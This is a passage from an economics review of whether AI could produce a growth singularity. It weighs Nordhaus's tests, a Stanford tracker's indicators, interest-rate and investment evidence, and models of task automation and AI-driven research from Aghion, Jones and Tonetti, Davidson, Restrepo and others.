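Six of the twelve indicators were mild or strong, whereas random fluctuations alone since 2010 would be expected to produce two or three. But the six are limited evidence of acceleration, because the method compares each indicator with a flat line. An indicator that was already rising before 2010 can earn the top grade by continuing to rise at the same rate. The lab chose this method so that the persistence of a trend would count as evidence, and it describes both strong indicators as continuing their historical upward trends. These two indicators closely resemble the two tests that were positive for Nordhaus, and they share the same weakness, because capital's share still includes every kind of capital and research assets include drug development as well as AI.

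The neutral grades are more informative. Near a singularity, growth in output and productivity would have to speed up, and capital would have to produce more of its own supply chain. The network-adjusted share in electronics was flat or slightly falling, and the highest share in any industry was below its peak from earlier in the century.

Productivity growth can recover from the slow 2010s and still receive a neutral grade, because the baseline includes the fast growth of the late 1990s and early 2000s. According to Bontadini and colleagues, US labor productivity growth has accelerated since 2017, and the production and use of software account for about half of both the growth and the acceleration. Industries that produce software make up about 6 percent of the nonfarm economy but contributed more than 40 percent of the acceleration in total factor productivity growth. A national average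 hides this kind of early, concentrated change, though the software industry would also grow fast in an ordinary technology boom.

The grades can also change on small movements. The real interest rate was graded neutral at the launch in June and mild by July 1, but the Stanford Digital Economy Lab both times described it as elevated but not decisively outside the historical range.

At the launch, the lab's director, Erik Brynjolfsson, warned against relying on "anecdotes or lagging indicators", but most of this tracker's indicators are lagging. Its designers chose direct measures of economic impact over leading indicators that they considered more speculative. This reduces the risk of false alarms but makes a late warning more likely.

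### Interest rates and investment

Prices and spending that depend on expectations could move earlier. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that real interest rates would rise before transformative AI arrived, whether it turned out well or badly. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and so do people who think they may be dead. With less saving, borrowers have to offer more. In the simplest version of the theory,

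real interest rate = impatience + expected growth of consumption.

With impatience at 1 percent, certainty of 30 percent annual growth implies a real rate of 31 percent. Growth expected to start later would also raise long-term rates today. If investors were sure of five years at 2 percent followed by five at 30, the ten-year real rate would be about 17 percent, far above anything in the history of US inflation-protected bonds, which began in 1997. On this theory, the mildly elevated rates of 2026 mean that bond investors do not confidently expect such growth.

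How much the safe interest rate rises depends heavily on how confident investors are that rapid growth will come. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, model an economy in which AI is expected to raise long-run growth to about 7 percent a year, but with large risks. The simple formula would put the real rate at 8 percent. In their model, the safe rate rises by only about half a percentage point, while the extra return investors demand for holding shares rises by about three points. A safe bond pays the same amount whether or not the boom comes, and people value that payment most if it doesn't. Investors could thus take a singularity seriously and still accept a low rate on safe bonds.

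That makes low real rates less reassuring than Chow and colleagues suggest. High rates are ambiguous too, because government borrowing and the global supply of savings also affect them. And bond markets can only show what investors believe, which may be wrong.

Investment has moved much more than interest rates. Wachter and Wachter report that the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025, and is forecast to reach about $755 billion in 2026. The 2026 total would equal 2.4 percent of US GDP, compared with about 1.5 percent at the peak of the telecommunications boom in the late 1990s. It would also equal about 14 percent of US private fixed investment, up from 3 percent in 2022. These ratios for the five companies are too high because some of their spending takes place abroad.

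Nordhaus's test would register this surge slowly because it looks at the whole stock of capital, which includes decades of old buildings and equipment. Even a doubling of new investment takes years to change the composition of that stock. Spending rises by 69 percent in one year and nearly doubles in the next, before accounting for better chips, which is also a reason to take the lower rows of the sensitivity table seriously for AI capital.

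Wachter and Wachter go further and infer future growth from the spending. They assume that these firms expect at least to break even, and calculate that the AI sector must become about 2.7 times more productive to justify the investment projected through 2027. That increase alone would add 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030. They then suppose a 50 percent chance of another jump of the same size in each of two years. If both jumps happen, a case they call the singularity, the added growth is 58 points according to the paper's abstract and about 40 according to its introduction. Even 58 points over four years is about 12 percent a year, which falls short of Nordhaus's 20 percent even with ordinary growth added.

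The investment figures are reliable up to 2025, but the inference drawn from them has much weaker support. No firm had issued formal guidance for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter built that year's total of $1,090 billion from contracts, leases and revenue forecasts. The 50 percent chances are an assumption, chosen to represent maximum uncertainty. Firms may also be spending too much, as telecommunications companies did in the 1990s, or spending defensively because their rivals are investing.

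In the basic model, AI firms can also sell any amount of output at a constant price, whereas in Nordhaus's account the outcome depends on whether the use of computing grows faster than its price falls. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that AI and the physical economy may be poor substitutes, in which case growth from AI eventually stalls, but they represent this possibility only as a chance that further jumps do not occur.

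## Later models of growth with AI

Nordhaus built his tests on the premise that growth can become unbounded only if the elasticity of substitution in production is above one. Later models add two mechanisms. Firms can automate one task after another until no task needs a person, which changes the elasticity. AI can also do research, so technology improves faster as it advances, rather than at the constant rate Nordhaus assumed.

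### Automating one task at a time

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat production as a large set of tasks, some done by people and the rest by machines. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another, meaning the elasticity of substitution between them, *σ*, is below one. For example, a restaurant with no cook gains nothing from faster bookings. The tasks that still need people therefore limit output, however good the machines become.

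In this model, two forces push capital's share of income in opposite directions. Let *m* be the fraction of tasks that machines do. When *σ* is one half, the ratio of capital's share to labor's is

[*m* / (1 − *m*)]² ÷ (*K* / *L*).

Raising *m* from 50 to 60 percent multiplies the ratio by 2.25. Doubling capital per worker halves it, because machines' work becomes cheap while people's work stays scarce. In one simulation, firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Growth settles at a steady rate and capital's share levels off at about one third, even though machines end up doing nearly every task. In another simulation, automation runs at exactly the pace that keeps capital's share constant, and growth rises for 150 years. Such an exact balance is unlikely, but the simulation shows that growth can accelerate without the rise in capital's share that Nordhaus looked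 for.

Once machines can do every task, output becomes proportional to capital, *Y* = *AK*, and

growth of *Y* = *g* + *sA* − *δ*,

where *g* is the rate at which technology improves, *s* the share of output invested and *δ* the rate at which capital wears out. This is the late phase of Nordhaus's model, but the economy can enter it without his 70-year wait. Suppose capital is worth 2.5 years of output (so *A* is 0.4), people invest 20 percent of output, capital wears out at 5 percent a year and technology improves by 10 percent. Growth is then 13 percent a year as soon as automation is complete and 21 percent seven years later.

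Nordhaus's premise holds in a narrow sense. When machines can do everything people do, capital and labor are effectively perfect substitutes, so the elasticity of substitution between them is far above one. But an estimate from past data describes an economy in which many tasks still needed people. Jones and Tonetti (2026) also point out in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that when firms can respond to prices by automating more tasks, the elasticity between capital and labor no longer equals the elasticity between tasks. An estimate below one today therefore cannot rule out a singularity later.

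Partial automation has a much smaller effect. With *σ* at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use, if tasks with 5 percent of the weight in production always need people, infinite productivity in all the others raises output only about 3.6 times. Physical limits can also hold back output, even if no task needs people. Aghion and colleagues note that computing speeds have risen by a factor of about 100 billion since the Second World War, while power plants have improved modestly and thermodynamics limits their further gains.

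### When AI does research

In the 2017 revision, Nordhaus mentioned models in which research builds on its own results and growth can tend to infinity. He set them aside because productivity had not accelerated and because they assume no diminishing returns to research. He also noted that this mechanism does not depend on substituting information for labor. His claim that unbounded growth "can only arise with elastic substitution on the supply side" is therefore true of his own model but not in general.

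The simplest case takes a few lines. Let *A* be the level of technology and suppose its growth rate *g* equals *A* to the power *e*, in units that make any constant equal to one. Whenever *A* rises by 1 percent, *g* rises by *e* percent. Since *A* grows at the rate *g*, the growth rate itself grows at the rate *e* × *g*, so each year it rises by

*e* × *g*².

Solving this equation gives

1/*g* after *t* years = 1/*g* today − *e* × *t*.

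The right-hand side reaches zero after 1/(*e* × *g*) years, when growth and output become infinite. With *g* at 2 percent and *e* at 0.5, that takes 100 years. Growth takes 50 years to rise from 2 to 4 percent and another 25 to reach 8 percent, and each further doubling takes half as long as the one before. Going from 4 to 20 percent takes (25 − 5)/*e*, or 20/*e*, years, which is 40 years when *e* is 0.5 and under seven when it is 3.

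In Nordhaus's example, the growth rate doubles about every seven years, so output stays finite at every date. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type I explosion. The path here is what they call a Type II explosion, in which the doubling times shrink so fast that their sum is finite and output becomes infinite at a finite date. No real economy can produce infinite output, so the equations must stop applying by that date.

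All of this requires *e* to be positive. Better technology raises output, which pays for more research, but ideas also get harder to find. Jones and Tonetti use an earlier estimate that each 1 percent increase in the stock of ideas cuts the growth produced by a given research effort by 3 percent. For growth to speed up, research effort would then have to rise by more than 3 percent for every 1 percent increase in the stock. AI might search for ideas faster than people, but, as Aghion and colleagues point out, it cannot increase the number of ideas there are to find.

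They also derive a condition for explosive growth when firms automate only part of the work. It applies when the elasticity between tasks is exactly one. If better technology raises output one for one, growth explodes when

*r* / [(1 − *m*) × *d*] > 1,

where *r* is the automated fraction of research, *m* the automated fraction of production and *d* the percentage by which 1 percent more ideas slows further progress. With *d* at 3, even fully automated research is not enough unless machines also do more than two thirds of production. With *m* at 40 percent, roughly capital's current share of income, *d* would have to be below 1.67. This fits the conclusion of Trammell and Korinek that automating all production would by itself raise growth dramatically, whereas automating research would speed up the change but might not produce it alone.

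### The case for explosive growth

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, asked whether world output could grow by more than 30 percent a year at some point before 2100. He started from 10,000 years of history, over which growth accelerated greatly. For most of that time, higher output supported more people, more capital and better technology, which raised output further. This feedback loop broke when families began to have fewer children as they grew richer, and growth per head in the leading economies has been steady for about 150 years. AI could restore the loop, because an economy can use extra output to build more AI workers.

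Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, add that the AI workforce could expand very quickly and that automating many tasks in a short time would itself produce a burst of output. They examine nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and find that none decisively rules out growth ten times faster than today's. They consider such growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labor, but think high confidence is unwarranted because land, energy and other capital may be slow to accumulate and nobody knows how fast automation will proceed.

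Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) puts this reasoning into an adjustable simulation. Investment buys computing power, which improves AI and lets it automate more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. Unlike Nordhaus's model, it includes the costs of expanding capital quickly. Its results depend on the parameters users choose, so it is better for testing which assumptions matter than for predicting a date.

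Automating AI research itself could lead to a singularity much sooner. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several research sectors whose discoveries help one another, while higher output funds more research in each. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and just 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. The formula above helps explain this speed. At an *e* of 0.5, a technology that improves by 2 percent a year takes a century to explode, but one that already improves by 50 percent a year takes four years.

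The six-year result depends on whether research runs short of something that AI cannot supply. Davidson and colleagues found that bottlenecks do not prevent the explosion if task automation advances fast enough. A shortage of computers for experiments is harder to overcome through automation. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu estimate how readily AI developers can replace computing power with researchers' work. In their baseline model, the two are strong substitutes, so a software explosion could proceed with little extra hardware. When they account for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced models, the elasticity of substitution falls to about zero, and extra research labor achieves little without more computers. Two reasonable ways of measuring the same input therefore give opposite answers, and the data on research computing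 and wages are limited, so this evidence does not settle the question.

Research could speed up even if it always needs some people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research tasks as poor substitutes for one another. In the model, progress both makes AI researchers cheaper to run and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half and AI labor is plentiful, halving the human-only share quadruples total research output, because each remaining human-only task gets twice as many people and there are half as many bottlenecks. But the model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so it does not address Whitfill and Wu's objection. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists training compute and high-quality data as further possible bottlenecks.

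### The case for slower growth

Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over the next decade. According to Jones and Tonetti, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of his empirical choices and estimated 0.7 points. Even the higher estimate is far below the growth expected in a singularity, but both estimates cover only a decade, so they do not rule out a growth explosion that starts later.

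Charles Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth accelerates only after AI has automated the vast majority of "weak links", the tasks that hold back everything else. The Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) stresses that Jones expects this delay even though he accepts that AI will keep improving very rapidly.

A formula from Jones and Tonetti gives a sense of the size of the effect. If tasks that account for a share *x* of costs become infinitely productive, output is multiplied by

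[1 / (1 − *x*)] to the power *σ* / (1 − *σ*).

Software accounts for about 2 percent of US output, so making it infinitely productive raises output by less than 1 percent when *σ* is 0.3. Doing the same for all cognitive work, which they put at one third of output, raises it by just under a fifth. With *σ* at 0.75, the same change would more than triple output. The formula leaves out any effect on research, which they add in a full simulation with two settings:

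| | Machines improve as in US business since 1950 | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly improvement beyond people's | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth per person | 2.5% in 2075 | 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 |
| Strength of feedback (above 1 is explosive) | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Long run, if automation only approaches 100% | steady 19% a year | infinite income before 2060 |

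The feedback measure minus one corresponds to *e*. In the computer-industry setting, the simple formula gives 23 years to infinite income, but in the simulation weak links delay it to about 40 years. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent a year, which did not happen, so its 2060 date is best read as 40 years after such growth begins.

In the business setting, the feedback measure is just below one, the threshold for explosive growth. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, a long-run capital share of 38 percent instead of 36 would push it above one, although the explosion would still be very slow. The 3.6-point estimate also depends heavily on the measured rate of automation, which they obtained by asking ChatGPT which tasks US industries had automated and when. They call this a "heroic measurement". If the true rate was half as fast, the estimate falls to 0.1 points. Their March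 2026 draft is marked preliminary.

In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor objects that even Jones and Tonetti's fastest case assumes automation will come too late. He expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with the 13 percent he cites from a different version of their paper. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces most of this disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti's model supports that reading, since growth can explode in either setting once machines do every task. The dispute is mainly about how soon that could happen and whether some tasks will always need people.

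### Wages after full automation

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which AI can do all work, given enough computing power. He separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy, from supplementary work, such as live performance, which can stay fixed while the economy grows. As computing power expands, AI takes on all the bottleneck work. Output then depends on the sum of computing power and human work, where human work is measured by the computing power needed to replace it. Output grows at the same rate as computing power.

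In Restrepo's model, nobody would pay a worker more than it costs to have a computer do the same work, so wages hit a ceiling and labor's share of income falls to zero. Labor's share also falls to zero in Nordhaus's simulation, but wages soar. Restrepo also shows that total wages end up at least as high as before AI. Workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so in competitive markets they must earn at least that much in total. Some groups of workers can still lose, and the argument can fail if workers lose land or energy to higher bids from the AI economy.

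Wages do rise in the version of his model in which AI also does science, because better technology raises the value of all work. If computing power grows by 30 percent a year and ideas get harder to find at the rate Jones and Tonetti assume, output grows by 40 percent a year and wages by 10 percent. Growth stays constant because he assumes that computing power grows at a fixed rate that doesn't depend on output. If people could use the extra output to buy more computers, as in Nordhaus's model, each advance in technology would make computing power grow faster, and economic growth would accelerate.

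Labor's share of income might not fall until late in AI's development. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain's at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸. Eight billion people therefore have roughly 8,000 to 8 million times the capacity of all computers. If computing capacity doubled every year, it would take 13 to 23 years to match that of human brains, and until then labor could keep more than half of income in his model.

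### Which of Nordhaus's signs would appear

None of these economists designed a model around Nordhaus's tests, but their assumptions imply when his signs should appear.

| Model | Early signs | Late or absent signs |
|---|---|---|
| Aghion and colleagues, automated production | Faster productivity growth | Elasticity above one appears only near full automation; capital's share may stay flat |
| Aghion and colleagues, automated research | Faster productivity growth | Elasticity and capital's share in production need not change |
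| Davidson; Erdil and Besiroglu | Rising share of information capital | Productivity growth and capital's share rise once AI replaces much labor |
| *GATE* | Rising share of information capital, as investment comes first | Productivity growth follows automation |
| Davidson and colleagues | Possibly none outside the software industry | Productivity growth rises shortly before the explosion; capital's share may barely move |
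| Acemoglu | None within a decade | Productivity growth barely changes |
| Jones and Tonetti | Slowly rising productivity growth | Capital's share may rise, fall or stay flat; elasticity between tasks stays at 0.3 |
| Restrepo | Rising share of information capital | Capital's share approaches 100 percent; productivity growth rises only if AI does science |

The capital-output ratio is of little use in any of these models, because whether it rises or falls depends on how statisticians count capital. Nordhaus's sixth test cannot distinguish between the growth paths either, because mismeasurement could hide gains on any of them.

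Productivity growth is the most widely shared sign, but it can show an acceleration without indicating where it leads. In Jones and Tonetti's business setting, growth follows almost the same path for 75 years whether it later explodes, levels off or fades. The outcome depends on whether machines can eventually do the last few percent of tasks, which cannot be determined from data collected in the decades before they reach those tasks.
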